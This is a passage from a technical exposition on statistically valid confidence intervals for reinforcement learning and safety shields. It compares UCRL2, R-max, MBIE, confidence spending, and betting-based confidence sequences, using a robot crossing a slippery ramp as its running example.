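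Each phase therefore either doubles the count of at least one pair or gives a pair its first visit. A pair with N visits can have doubled its count at most log₂ N times. The number of phases is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly over the pairs, and Jaksch and colleagues show that after T ≥ SA steps it is at most

SA log₂( 8T / (SA) ).

The robot's world has six pairs, so in a million steps UCRL2 computes at most 122 policies.

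The confidence sets hold at every time step whether or not the algorithm uses them, so this schedule doesn't affect their validity. The schedule matters for the reward and the computing time. During a phase the agent relies on increasingly outdated sets, but a set that contained the true distribution still contains it and is only wider than necessary. A count at most doubles within a phase, except when it goes from zero to one, so the sets are at most about √2 times as wide as the latest data would allow, apart from the slowly growing logarithm.

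The confidence sets could be narrower if an algorithm updated each pair's estimate only when that pair's own count reached 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the union bound would then have to cover only 20 counts in a million steps. UCRL2 can't use this smaller union bound because when one pair's count doubles, it updates the estimates for all the other pairs at whatever counts they have reached.

### Using only the first m visits

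R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), an older algorithm, avoids the union over counts by using a single count for each pair. It starts with every pair marked as unknown and has the agent assume that unknown pairs yield the highest possible reward, so the agent seeks them out. Once the algorithm has recorded K₁ outcomes for a pair, it marks the pair as known and enters the observed frequencies into the model.

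K₁ is fixed in advance, so the estimate is the average of the first K₁ entries on the tape, and a fixed-sample bound applies. The bound still holds even though it is random when the pair becomes known. If the agent never reaches K₁ visits, the algorithm never uses an estimate for that pair. The union bound has to cover only the pairs.

A fixed count is less attractive for a shield. If the designers of the robot's shield fix the count at 185 crossings, they can use the ordinary Hoeffding interval. But if the true slip probability is 0.10, the interval's upper end will be below 0.2 only if the robot slips at most 18 times, which has a probability of about one half. Otherwise the shield blocks an acceptable ramp, and further crossings cannot change the result because the algorithm ignores them.

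The count in the theorem is also enormous. Brafman and Tennenholtz set

K₁ = max( ⌈(4NTR_max/ε)³⌉, ⌈−6 ln³(δ/(6Nk²))⌉ ) + 1,

where N is the number of states, k the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, ε the permitted loss in average reward, and T the number of steps after which the best policy's average reward has settled. With three states, T = 2, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 13.8 million visits per pair.

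Strehl and Littman's model-based interval estimation (MBIE) updates its intervals after each of the first m visits to a pair and ignores all later outcomes. There are at most SAm transition intervals and SAm reward intervals, and each gets a failure probability of δ/(2SAm). By the union bound, all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The L1 radius after n visits is √( 2 ln((2^S − 2)/δ_T) / n ), where δ_T is the failure probability given to one transition interval. Because the number of intervals is known beforehand, the radius does not grow with time between visits, whereas UCRL2's does.

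MBIE's theoretical bound on the number of poor decisions is slightly worse than R-max's, because the union bound covers m intervals per pair instead of one. In practice, the intermediate intervals let MBIE abandon a clearly inferior action early, while R-max must try it m times. Strehl and Littman compared the algorithms over the first 5,000 steps in two small environments. In RiverSwim, where the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, all the algorithms did well. In SixArms, where each of six slot machines can lead to a different prize room, MBIE quickly ruled out the poor machines. R-max either settled too early on an inferior machine or wasted many trials, depending on m.

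However, these experiments do not test the intervals' coverage. Strehl and Littman tuned the widths for reward, and an agent can earn high reward with intervals that carry no guarantee. In RiverSwim, the best width for the transition interval was zero. In SixArms, the best L1 radius was 0.08/√n. With seven states, even a 95% guarantee for a single pair at a single count requires a radius of 3.96/√n, about fifty times as large. The best setting for R-max used 16 visits per pair in RiverSwim and 6 in SixArms.

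### Optimism and caution

UCRL2 picks an MDP from its confidence sets in which an agent could earn nearly the highest average reward, then follows a policy that is nearly optimal there. The calculation resembles a robust shield's worst-case value iteration, except that it assumes the best case. For each state-action pair, it adds half the L1 radius to the probability of the most valuable next state and takes the same amount from the least valuable ones. Jaksch and colleagues note that the procedure can also work with a separate interval for each transition.

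Suppose the ramp's estimated slip probability is 0.10 and the L1 radius is 0.2. UCRL2 plans for a slip probability of 0, while a cautious shield plans for 0.2. Like the shield's guarantee, UCRL2's optimism depends on the sets containing the true distributions. If they do, its best case is either at least as good as the true optimum or only slightly worse.

UCRL2 and a cautious shield differ most on an action that nobody has tried. UCRL2 gives the action the highest value its confidence set allows, so the agent has a reason to try it, and each visit shrinks the set. A cautious shield assumes that an untried ramp always leads to the stairwell. It blocks the ramp, so the visit count stays at zero and the interval never narrows unless data come from another source.

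States that the agent has never reached cause problems whether the algorithm treats them as reachable or unreachable. However long UCRL2 runs, its confidence sets allow a small probability of moving to any such state, and the algorithm assumes that the state gives the highest reward. If the state is unreachable, UCRL2 can fail to find the best policy. Similarly, the shield can never rule out a rare transition to the stairwell. Jaksch and colleagues suggest setting the probability of every unobserved transition to zero and adding some extra exploration. If a zero is wrong, UCRL2 loses reward until the agent observes the transition, but a shield could allow a dangerous action.

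UCRL2's main theorem also allows errors that a shield cannot, because it bounds regret, the difference between the reward an optimal policy would earn on average and the reward the agent collects. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most 34DS√( AT ln(T/δ) ) for every T > 1. D is the diameter of the MDP, the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest policy. If the robot cannot get out of the stairwell, the diameter is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The confidence sets remain valid, since the proof of their validity does not use the diameter.

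The choice of t⁷ in the first step of the proof also reflects the focus on regret. To bound the regret after T steps, Jaksch and colleagues let the confidence sets fail during the first T^(1/4) steps, because the phases that begin there can lose at most √T in reward. A sixth power remains after the union over counts, so the chance of a failure in later steps shrinks like 1/T^(5/4), which has a finite sum over all T. A fifth power would give only 1/T, whose sum is infinite. A shield cannot ignore failures in its early steps, because a single one can send the robot down the stairs. It can instead rely on the bound of 0.07δ on the total chance of failure, which includes the early steps.

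The same applies when the environment changes. For an MDP that changes a limited number of times, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 at increasing intervals and discard the old data each time. If a change falls between two restarts, the confidence sets may mix outcomes from before and after it and are no longer valid. The regret bound counts every step between those restarts as a loss. If the floor became oilier, a shielded robot would keep crossing the ramp on an outdated interval until the next restart.

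## Sampling until the interval looks good enough

UCRL2's confidence sets are wide because they stay valid whenever the algorithm stops or recomputes its policy. Statistical model checking, which estimates how a partly unknown system behaves from simulated runs, usually works with narrower fixed-sample intervals. Most of its algorithms for MDPs repeat three steps:

1. Simulate some runs and count the transitions.
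2. Compute an interval for each transition probability, which gives an interval MDP.
3. Solve the interval MDP to get a lower and an upper bound on the answer, such as the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal state.

If the two bounds are less than ε apart, the program reports them and stops. Otherwise it goes back to the first step and adds more runs.

Kueffner and colleagues list seven published algorithms with this structure. Six of them allow the intervals the whole failure probability δ in every round, as if no earlier round had happened. One of the six, from *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022), estimates long-run average reward. Its users may interrupt it at any time and read off the current bounds and confidence, which a fixed-sample interval does not allow. Another is the anytime learning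 method of Suilen and colleagues, although Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that its way of updating intervals rules out such a guarantee anyway.

The correctness proofs of these algorithms assume that only the last round matters, because only its intervals reach the user, and that these intervals are wrong with probability at most δ. But the last round isn't fixed in advance, since it is the first round whose data satisfy the stopping rule. The same problem arose when the user kept rebuilding a shield until the shortcut opened. Even if each interval is wrong at most 5% of the time, the one that ends the sampling can be wrong every time.

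The habit is common in simpler settings too. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed tools that estimate one probability for a whole system. Ten of them let the user specify a precision instead of a number of runs, and only two of the ten use a method with a proven guarantee by default. Most of the others compute an interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough.

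### A counterexample with four states

Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an MDP that is essentially a coin toss. In state s₁, the only action leads to s₂ with probability p and otherwise to a dead end, s₋. In s₂, the only action always leads to the goal, s₊, so the probability of reaching the goal from s₁ is p.

Their Lemma 1 covers every type of interval that always contains the observed frequency and whose largest possible width shrinks in proportion to √(ln(1/δ)/n). Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals both qualify. For any such type, there is a transition probability at which, for every sufficiently small δ, the interval is certain to miss the true value at some sample size.

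The proof takes p = 1/2 and uses the law of the iterated logarithm. Each success scores +1 and each failure −1, and Sₙ is the sum of the first n scores. |Sₙ| is typically about √n, but over an endless run the sum makes larger and larger excursions from zero. The law gives their size. The ratio of |Sₙ| to √(2n ln ln n) comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, and it exceeds any larger number only finitely often.

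The observed frequency differs from 1/2 by |Sₙ|/(2n), so errors of about √(ln ln n / (2n)) keep recurring. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), the same expression with ln(2/δ) in place of ln ln n. Since ln(2/δ) is constant and ln ln n grows without limit, the error must eventually exceed the margin at some n.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. The recurring errors outgrow Hoeffding's margin once n exceeds e^(2/δ), which for δ = 0.05 is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ observations. In an unlucky run, the interval can miss the true value much earlier, but the lemma gives no probability for that. The lemma proves that reusing δ cannot be valid in general, but not how much harm the reuse does in a program that runs for a few hours.

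### Ten looks at the same data

Medical statisticians worked out the error rates for realistic numbers of looks decades ago, because doctors want to check a trial's results before it ends. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how often repeated tests find an effect that does not exist. Its results for success-or-failure data are exact. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (R-bloggers, 2014) simulates the same tests 10,000 times, for up to 150 observations, and its results nearly always match the 1969 ones to the first significant figure.

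James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports an example from McPherson's later work in which ten tests on accumulating data, each with a 5% error rate, produce at least one false positive nearly 20% of the time. Lowering each test's error rate to 1.07% brings the overall rate down to 5%.

A confidence interval misses the true value exactly when the corresponding test rejects it, so the same figures apply to ten sets of intervals. The chance of at least one miss is far below the union bound's 50% because the looks share data. The tenth look includes all the observations from the ninth, so the two tend to be right or wrong together.

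These rates are for tests whose real error rate is close to the stated one, but Hoeffding's interval is much wider than it needs to be. Even at p = 1/2, where the observations vary most, the 95% interval extends 2.7 standard deviations on either side and misses only about 0.7% of the time. That is below McPherson's 1.07%, so a program that checks similar intervals ten times, with δ = 0.05 each time, probably keeps its overall error rate within 5%.

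Kueffner and colleagues say the same looseness is why they found no Hoeffding program that fails reliably. But it doesn't fully protect someone who checks the interval after every observation from the 50th to the 10,000th. A normal approximation gives a roughly 10% chance that the interval misses p = 1/2 at least once.

### Stopping on the width or on an endpoint

Data-dependent stopping does not always invalidate a confidence interval. Suppose a program samples one state-action pair until its Hoeffding interval is narrower than 0.2. With δ = 0.05, the width is 2 × 1.358/√n regardless of the outcomes, so the program always stops after 185 observations. This number is known in advance, so the fixed-sample guarantee holds. Kueffner and colleagues use stopping on width to introduce their four-state example, but this rule is safe for a plain Hoeffding interval.

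There is a small exception at the edges, because programs cut off the part of an interval below 0. The clipped interval's width equals its upper end, so a rule about the width becomes a rule about the upper end. If the robot has not slipped in its first 47 crossings, the clipped interval runs from 0 to 0.198, and the program stops 138 observations early.

For a given number of crossings, Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower when the observed slip frequency is close to 0 or 1, so the data affect when the program stops. With the same target width of 0.2, it stops after 17 crossings if none end in a slip, but needs more than 100 if about half do. A sample with an extreme slip frequency therefore stops the program early, before more crossings can correct it.

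Kueffner and colleagues argue against repeated Clopper–Pearson intervals by citing an analysis in Frey's *Fixed-Width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Proportion* (2010). The analysis takes the chance that the interval misses the true probability at each stopping time and weights it by the chance of stopping there. In Budde and colleagues' plot for a half-width of 0.05 and a stated confidence of 90%, the coverage drops below 90% for some true probabilities.

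The law of the iterated logarithm has little bearing on this rule. The interval's largest possible width shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so a program that waits for a fixed width must stop by a known sample size and never reaches the huge counts at which a miss becomes certain. The necessary correction also seems to be modest. Frey uses a stricter error level at every look, chosen to give the intended overall coverage. *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion*, by Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues, reproduces the levels for a related rule, which stops on an adjusted normal-approximation interval. For 95% coverage, each look needs an error level of 3.56% if the target half-width is 0.10, and 4.87% if it is 0.01.

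Another remedy is to calculate a sufficient sample size beforehand and compute the interval only once. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues find that Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445 samples and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701.

A stopping rule that depends on an endpoint of the interval can do much more damage. An appendix by Kueffner and colleagues shows this with the same four states, but the program now has to estimate both transitions. (The paper swaps the two sample counts in places, but the argument works as follows.) Suppose the program samples the action in s₁ many times but hardly ever samples the one in s₂, for example because it restarts each run on reaching s₂. The interval for the second transition stays at [0, 1], while the interval for the first, [L, U], narrows toward p. Multiplying the two intervals gives [0, U] for the probability of reaching the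 goal.

The width of this product is U. If the required precision ε equals p, the program stops as soon as U < p, which is also when its answer first excludes the truth. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this is certain to happen, so the program is certain to stop with a wrong answer. The same holds for Hoeffding intervals, because the width of the answer now depends on the outcomes. A program that knows the transition graph could avoid this by working out that s₂ always leads to the goal, but not if s₂ is given a tiny chance of another outcome.

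The example works only if the user happens to pick a precision ε equal to the unknown probability p. If ε is smaller than p, the program may still stop on a wrong answer, but it is not certain to. If ε is larger than p, the program eventually stops, and its answer is usually right.

The worst rule would be to stop the first time the interval misses the true probability. This moment counts as a stopping time, which is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only what has been observed so far, because the true probability is a fixed number even though the user does not know it. Kueffner and colleagues use this rule to prove that an interval is valid at every stopping time if and only if it is valid at all sample sizes at once. Nobody can follow the rule on purpose without knowing the true probability. But if a user waits for the upper end to drop below a threshold that happens to equal the true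 probability, they will stop the first time the interval falls entirely below it.

### A shield's admission test

A robust shield allows an action once the upper bound on its risk is at most λ. Budde and colleagues describe the same test for a general threshold, where the answer is yes if the whole interval lies below the threshold, no if it all lies above, and "unknown" otherwise. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the test is as reliable as the interval. If the shield instead keeps an action blocked while the answer is "unknown" and tests again when there are more data, the time at which it admits the action is a stopping time that depends on an endpoint of the interval. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues applies such a test at each recomputation.

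In the ramp example, λ plays the role that ε plays in the appendix example. Suppose a supervisor lets the robot practise crossing the ramp on a safety rope while the shield still blocks the ramp in normal work. After every crossing, the shield computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the slip probability, and it opens the ramp when the upper end is below 0.2. The shield can first open the ramp after 17 crossings, if there were no slips. After that, it opens the ramp if there was at most one slip in 26 crossings, two in 34, three in 41 or four in 48.

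If the true risk equals λ, the shield is certain to open the ramp eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm. At that moment its interval lies entirely below the true risk. Opening the ramp is still correct, because the shield permits a risk of exactly 0.2, but the interval is not 95% reliable. If another action sometimes leads to the ramp, the shield will use the same underestimate to calculate that action's risk, and may allow it even though its true risk exceeds the limit.

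If the true risk is above λ, opening the ramp is a safety error, but the error is no longer certain to happen. The observed frequency converges to the true probability, so after some point the interval's upper end stays above 0.2, and the shield can make the mistake only before then. If it does and keeps updating, it will close the ramp again, but the robot may already have fallen.

These probabilities follow from the binomial distribution and the five conditions above:

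| True slip probability | Ramp opened by a single look after 48 crossings | Ramp opened at some point by looking after each of 48 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.21 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

With a single look at the interval, a ramp with a risk above 0.2 opens at most 2.5% of the time, because the other half of the 5% belongs to the other end of the interval. If the risk is 0.21, checking the interval after every crossing pushes the chance of this error above 2.5% within 48 crossings. If the risk is 0.25, the chance is almost five times that of a single look, but still within 2.5%.

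No cap below 100% on the chance of wrongly opening a ramp holds for all risks above λ. At a true risk of exactly 0.2, the chance that the shield opens the ramp within N crossings approaches 1 as N grows. For any fixed N, this chance changes continuously with the true risk, so it is almost the same at a risk slightly above 0.2. A shield that checks its interval often enough will therefore nearly always admit a ramp whose risk is just above the limit. Admitting such a ramp does little direct harm because it barely exceeds the limit. The admissions that matter most come from ramps like the one at 0.25, where the error rate rises several times over but stays low.

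With Hoeffding intervals, the same shield makes far fewer errors. It cannot open the ramp before 47 clean crossings, and at a true risk of 0.25 the probability of such a run is about one in 750,000. At a true risk of exactly 0.2, the observations vary less than at 1/2, so Hoeffding's margin is even more generous. The recurring errors outgrow this margin only after about 10¹³⁸ crossings, and the chance of admission within the first million is less than 2% by a normal approximation. A designer who reuses δ with Hoeffding intervals therefore has no proof but will rarely see a wrong admission. Switching to Clopper–Pearson to save data gives up most of this extra margin.

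### Spending the failure probability

The fix is to divide δ among the looks, which is called confidence spending. In Kueffner and colleagues' general version, the designers choose a grid of increasing sample sizes n₁, n₂, n₃, … and a function h with 1/h(1) + 1/h(2) + 1/h(3) + … ≤ 1. At the i-th sample size, they compute an ordinary fixed-sample interval with failure probability δ/h(i). By Theorem 1, the probability that all these intervals contain the true value is at least 1 − δ.

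The proof is a union bound. The i-th interval misses the true value with probability at most δ/h(i), and these probabilities add up to at most δ even if the list never ends. All the intervals are therefore correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, so it no longer matters which look ends the sampling or opens the ramp. The designers may also intersect each new interval with all the earlier ones, so that the bounds never get wider.

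The algorithm that divides δ is the oldest of the seven that Kueffner and colleagues list. It comes from *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) and alternates between simulating runs and computing bounds. The first computation gets δ/2, the second δ/4, and the i-th δ/2ⁱ. The algorithm splits each round's share among all the transitions it might have seen. By the paper's first theorem, a user can stop the algorithm at any time and get bounds that are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, however many runs it simulates per round. Kueffner and colleagues found a bug in the published code, which did not distribute the confidence as the paper describes, and had to reimplement the method.

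Halving is one case of exponential spending, in which the i-th look's share of δ is proportional to 1/aⁱ for some a > 1. In polynomial spending, the share is proportional to 1/iᵃ. With a = 2, the quadratic rule, the i-th look gets 6δ/(π²i²), because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Halving gives more to the second through fifth looks, and the quadratic rule gives more from the sixth look on. The 20th look gets about a millionth of δ under halving and about 1/660 of δ under the quadratic rule.

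The width at the i-th look is proportional to √( ln(h(i)/δ) / nᵢ ), so it depends on how fast h grows compared with the grid. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the width for three kinds of grid. In the table, n is the current sample size, b and c set the spacing of the grid, and C is the constant that makes the shares add up to δ. The table lists widths up to a constant factor.

| Grid | Share proportional to 1/iᵃ | Share proportional to 1/aⁱ |
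|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, nᵢ = b·i | √( (a ln(n/b) + ln(C/δ)) / n ) | √( ((n/b) ln a + ln(C/δ)) / n ) |
| Polynomial, nᵢ = b·iᶜ | √( ((a/c) ln(n/b) + ln(C/δ)) / n ) | √( ((n/b)^(1/c) ln a + ln(C/δ)) / n ) |
| Exponential, nᵢ = b·cⁱ | √( (a ln log_c(n/b) + ln(C/δ)) / n ) | √( (log_c(n/b) ln a + ln(C/δ)) / n ) |

In the upper right entry, which combines exponential spending with an evenly spaced grid, the intervals never shrink to zero, however much data the algorithm collects (Corollary 1). The number of looks on such a grid is proportional to n, and under exponential spending each look adds ln a to the logarithm. The logarithm therefore grows as fast as n, and dividing it by n leaves the constant (ln a)/b.

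If a pair receives b new observations and δ halves in every round, Hoeffding's margin approaches √( ln 2 / (2b) ) from above. With 100 observations per round, the limit is 0.059. With 10 it is 0.186, so a ramp on which the robot slips 10% of the time would stay blocked forever at λ = 0.2.

Ashok and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs in every round of their experiments. The limit is then 0.006 for a pair that each run visits once, which is fine enough for most purposes, but 0.186 again for a pair that only one run in a thousand reaches. Their second theorem is that, for any desired precision, some schedule of simulations makes the algorithm stop almost surely with bounds that precise. These limits are consistent with the theorem because it only establishes that such a schedule exists, and the one they construct needs an infeasible number of runs.

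The ramp gives a sense of the cost. Suppose δ = 0.05, λ = 0.2, and the robot keeps slipping on exactly 10% of its crossings. With Hoeffding intervals, a single planned look needs 185 crossings to open the ramp. Repeated looks need more:

| When the shield looks | δ halves at each look | Quadratic spending |
|---|---|---|
| after every crossing | never | 889 |
| after every 10 crossings | never | 630 |
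| after every 100 crossings | 300 | 400 |
| after 10, 20, 40, 80, … crossings | 640 | 640 |

Halving works better than polynomial spending when the shield opens the ramp after a few looks, but it fails completely when there are many. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, on every grid, polynomial spending gives intervals at least as narrow as halving does once the number of looks is large enough. The last row shows the weakness of a sparse grid. Under either rule, the shield could open the ramp after about 390 crossings with the share available at the sixth look. But the sixth look comes at 320 crossings and the seventh at 640, so the shield must wait until at least 640.

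### Rounds and visits

Theorem 1 requires the designers to fix the sample sizes in advance. A program that recomputes its intervals after every 10,000 runs fixes the number of runs, but the number of visits to each pair depends on chance and the actions the program chose. Ashok and colleagues use the bounds from the previous round to steer each round of simulation, then put the visit count into Hoeffding's formula as if it were a planned sample size. Kueffner and colleagues call this algorithm sound. Strictly, dividing δ over the rounds only accounts for recomputing the intervals repeatedly. The random visit count within a round also needs an argument, such as UCRL2's union bound over all possible counts, although Hoeffding's bound is loose enough that the difference is probably unnoticeable in practice.

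Kueffner and colleagues propose an approach that avoids the gap by dividing δ in the reverse order. It first gives each state-action pair its own part of δ, then divides that part over the pair's own visits. The grid now consists of visit counts, such as the 10th, 20th and 30th crossing of the ramp, which the designers can list in advance without knowing when the robot will reach them. The first 20 crossings are 20 independent draws however the agent chose to make them, by the argument about outcomes on a tape. If the grid includes every count, the intervals are valid whenever the shield checks them, but this requires the 889 crossings in the first row of the table.

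Part of this loss of precision comes from the union bound, which doesn't account for the data that successive looks share. For ten looks at a total error of 5%, it allows an error of 0.5% per look, less than half the 1.07% that McPherson found would keep the total at 5%. Confidence sequences built without a union bound over every count can recover some of the lost precision.

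## Confidence sequences for a single state-action pair

Successive looks share data, and most confidence sequences account for this by tracking a single quantity from one look to the next. For the ramp's unknown slip probability p, this quantity measures the evidence against a candidate value q, such as 0.2. The evidence against each wrong candidate grows as the crossings accumulate. At any moment, the interval contains the candidates that still have only weak evidence against them.

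Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain the idea through gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with one euro and bets on every crossing, at odds that would be fair if the slip probability were q. If p equals q, no betting scheme makes money on average. If the gambler turns one euro into 20, either the gambler was very lucky or q is wrong, so we can drop q from the interval.

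### Fair bets and Ville's inequality

The gambler may use anything known before the outcome of a bet. At step t, this history consists of all earlier states, actions and outcomes, the random numbers the policy has drawn, the current shield, and the action the agent has just chosen. Such a growing record is called a filtration, which *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model of the information available at each time.

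Let M be the gambler's money. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the history, equals its present value. In a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the present value. A test martingale for a hypothesis starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is a martingale if the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality then states that, if the hypothesis is true,

P( M reaches 1/δ at any time ) ≤ δ.

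To prove it, suppose the gambler leaves the game as soon as M reaches 1/δ, or after T steps if that comes first. The expected amount stays the same at every step, both before and after the gambler leaves, so the expected final amount is 1. Let P be the probability that M reaches 1/δ within T steps. If it does, the gambler leaves with at least 1/δ, and otherwise with at least 0, so the expected final amount is at least P/δ. Therefore P/δ ≤ 1, so P ≤ δ. This holds for every T, and so also for an endless run. For a supermartingale, the expected final amount is at most 1, and the rest of the proof is the same.

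Markov's inequality gives the same bound at a single step fixed in advance. Ville's inequality extends it to all steps at once, without dividing δ among them.

### Predicting the next slip

Kueffner and colleagues use a betting scheme based on likelihood ratios. Before each crossing, the gambler predicts a slip with some probability u, which may depend on the history. A slip then changes M by the factor u/q, and a safe crossing changes it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If the true slip probability is q, the expected factor is

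q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1.

So M is a test martingale for any prediction made before the outcome. Poor predictions only make the gambler's wealth grow more slowly when q is wrong.

One convenient prediction comes from a Beta distribution over the slip probability, updated after every crossing. With a uniform prior, which treats all slip probabilities as equally plausible at the start, the prediction after k slips in n crossings is u = (k + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying the factors together gives

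M(q) = k! (n − k)! / ( (n + 1)! · qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ).

Suppose the gambler bets against q = 0.2 and the robot never slips. The first prediction is 1/2, so the first safe crossing lowers M to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. After three crossings M is 0.49, because the early predicted slip probabilities were too high. As the predictions improve, M rises above 1 after 12 crossings and above 20 after 29. With δ = 0.05, this rules out a slip probability of 0.2.

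Kueffner and colleagues also define a version that uses the frequency observed so far as its prediction. If the robot's first crossings are all safe, the formula as written gives a slip probability 0, so the first slip reduces M to 0 for every q. M then stays at 0, and no more values of q can be ruled out. The intervals remain valid but stop shrinking. Any practical version therefore has to keep its predictions away from 0 and 1, which the Beta prediction does automatically.

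### Letting the policy decide when to cross

So far the robot has crossed the ramp at every step. In a real run it also takes detours, and its policy decides when to cross on the basis of earlier slips. M remains a martingale if the gambler bets only when the robot crosses:

- If the action at step t is not a crossing, M stays as it is.
- If it is a crossing, M changes by a factor whose expected value, given the history, is 1.

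The history contains the chosen action, so we know which of the two cases applies before the outcome arrives. In both cases, the expected next value of M is its current value. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument for an experimenter who chooses at each step which of several hypotheses to collect data on. The history in that paper includes the random numbers that the sampling algorithm uses, so the argument also covers randomized policies.

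The bound from Ville's inequality therefore holds at every time step of the run simultaneously, whatever the policy and however often an algorithm recomputes the shield. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of bets so far, so it needs no special treatment. This argument relies on the Markov property, as the tape argument for UCRL2 does, but it doesn't require a union bound over the possible counts.

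For the robot that stops using the shortcut after its first slip, the Beta intervals would miss the true slip probability of 0.10 only if the robot first made 69 safe crossings in a row. The probability of such a run is 0.0007.

### Ten slips in a hundred crossings

A separate gambler bets against each q between 0 and 1, and the interval contains every q whose gambler has wealth of at most 1/δ. It can miss p only if the wealth of the gambler betting against p exceeds 1/δ. The probability that this ever happens is at most δ by Ville's inequality, which requires a fair game only for this gambler.

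The logarithm of M(q) is convex in q, with its minimum at the observed frequency (Lemma 3 of Kueffner and colleagues). The remaining candidates therefore form an interval, and a program can find each end by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains it.

For 10 slips in 100 crossings and δ = 0.05, the condition M(q) ≤ 20 becomes

−10 ln q − 90 ln(1 − q) ≤ ln( 101! / (10! 90!) ) + ln 20 = 35.097 + 2.996 = 38.093.

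The two sides are equal at q ≈ 0.029 and q ≈ 0.228. The gambler who bets against 0.25 has 105 euros, so 0.25 is excluded. The gambler who bets against 0.2 has only 2.94 euros, so 0.2 is not excluded, and a shield with a risk limit of 0.2 still blocks the ramp.

The next table compares this Beta interval with two fixed-sample intervals, also at 95%.

| Slips in 100 crossings | Clopper–Pearson, one planned look | Beta test, valid at every look | Hoeffding, one planned look |
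|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.036 | 0 to 0.073 | 0 to 0.136 |
| 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.029 to 0.228 | 0 to 0.236 |
| 50 | 0.398 to 0.602 | 0.345 to 0.655 | 0.364 to 0.636 |

With 10 slips, the Beta interval, which is valid at every look, is narrower than Hoeffding's, which is valid at only one. The Beta and Clopper–Pearson intervals both use the exact binomial probabilities, but the Beta interval is 0.199 wide and the Clopper–Pearson interval 0.127, because validity at every look requires a wider interval. Hoeffding's is wider still at this slip rate because it allows for the most variable outcomes possible, those of a fair coin. When half the crossings end in a slip, the outcomes are that variable, and Hoeffding's interval is narrower than the Beta interval.

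For large n, the Beta interval extends about

√( 2f(1 − f) · [ ln(1/δ) + ½ ln( n / (2πf(1 − f)) ) ] / n )

on either side of the observed frequency f. The factor f(1 − f) makes it narrow for rare outcomes, while the logarithm of n makes it lose ground slowly against a fixed-sample interval. At a slip rate of 10%, it stays narrower than a single planned Hoeffding interval until about 1.1 million crossings.

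A designer who expects slips to be rare can choose another prior. If the first prediction is a slip probability of 0.1, with the weight of ten earlier crossings, the interval for the same data shrinks to between 0.035 and 0.209. If the first prediction is 0.9 with the same weight, the interval runs from 0.006 to 0.373. The guarantee holds in both cases, as long as the designer chooses the prior before seeing the data.

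The Beta test also fixes the admission test from the previous section, in which the shield kept rechecking a Clopper–Pearson interval while the robot practised on a rope. At a true slip probability of 0.20, that shield had a 5.9% chance of opening the ramp within 48 crossings and was certain to open it eventually. With the Beta test, the chance within 48 crossings is 0.2%, and it never exceeds 5% however long the robot practises. At a true slip probability of 0.25, the chance within 48 crossings falls from 1.5% to 0.03%. The drawback is that the earliest the shield can open the ramp is after 29 safe crossings in a row, up from 17.

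### Martingale bounds for a planned moment

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, from the 1960s, extends Hoeffding's inequality to dependent data. It applies here if each crossing scores 1 − p for a slip and −p otherwise, and every other step scores 0. Given the history, each score has an expected value of 0, so the running total is a martingale. After T steps, the total is the number of slips minus p·N(s,a).

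The inequality bounds this sum, but its usual form depends on T, the number of steps on which the robot could have crossed. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(T ln(2/δ)/2), or about 136 slips, which does not constrain p if the robot crossed only 100 times.

Freedman's inequality, from 1975, works better for rarely visited pairs because it adds up the variance of each score given the history, and a step without a crossing adds nothing to this sum. But the designers must choose an upper limit for the sum in advance. Both inequalities are better suited to regret proofs, where the length of training is usually known, than to a shield that may use its intervals at any time.

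A small change turns Hoeffding's own inequality into a confidence sequence. Let x be 1 for a slip and 0 for a safe crossing. Hoeffding proved that, if the slip probability is q, the factor exp( g(x − q) − g²/8 ) has an expected value of at most 1 for every number g. The product of these factors is therefore a test supermartingale. Applying Ville's inequality in both directions, with δ/2 for each, gives an interval that extends

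ln(2/δ)/(g·n) + g/8

on either side of the observed frequency, and these intervals are valid at all n simultaneously.

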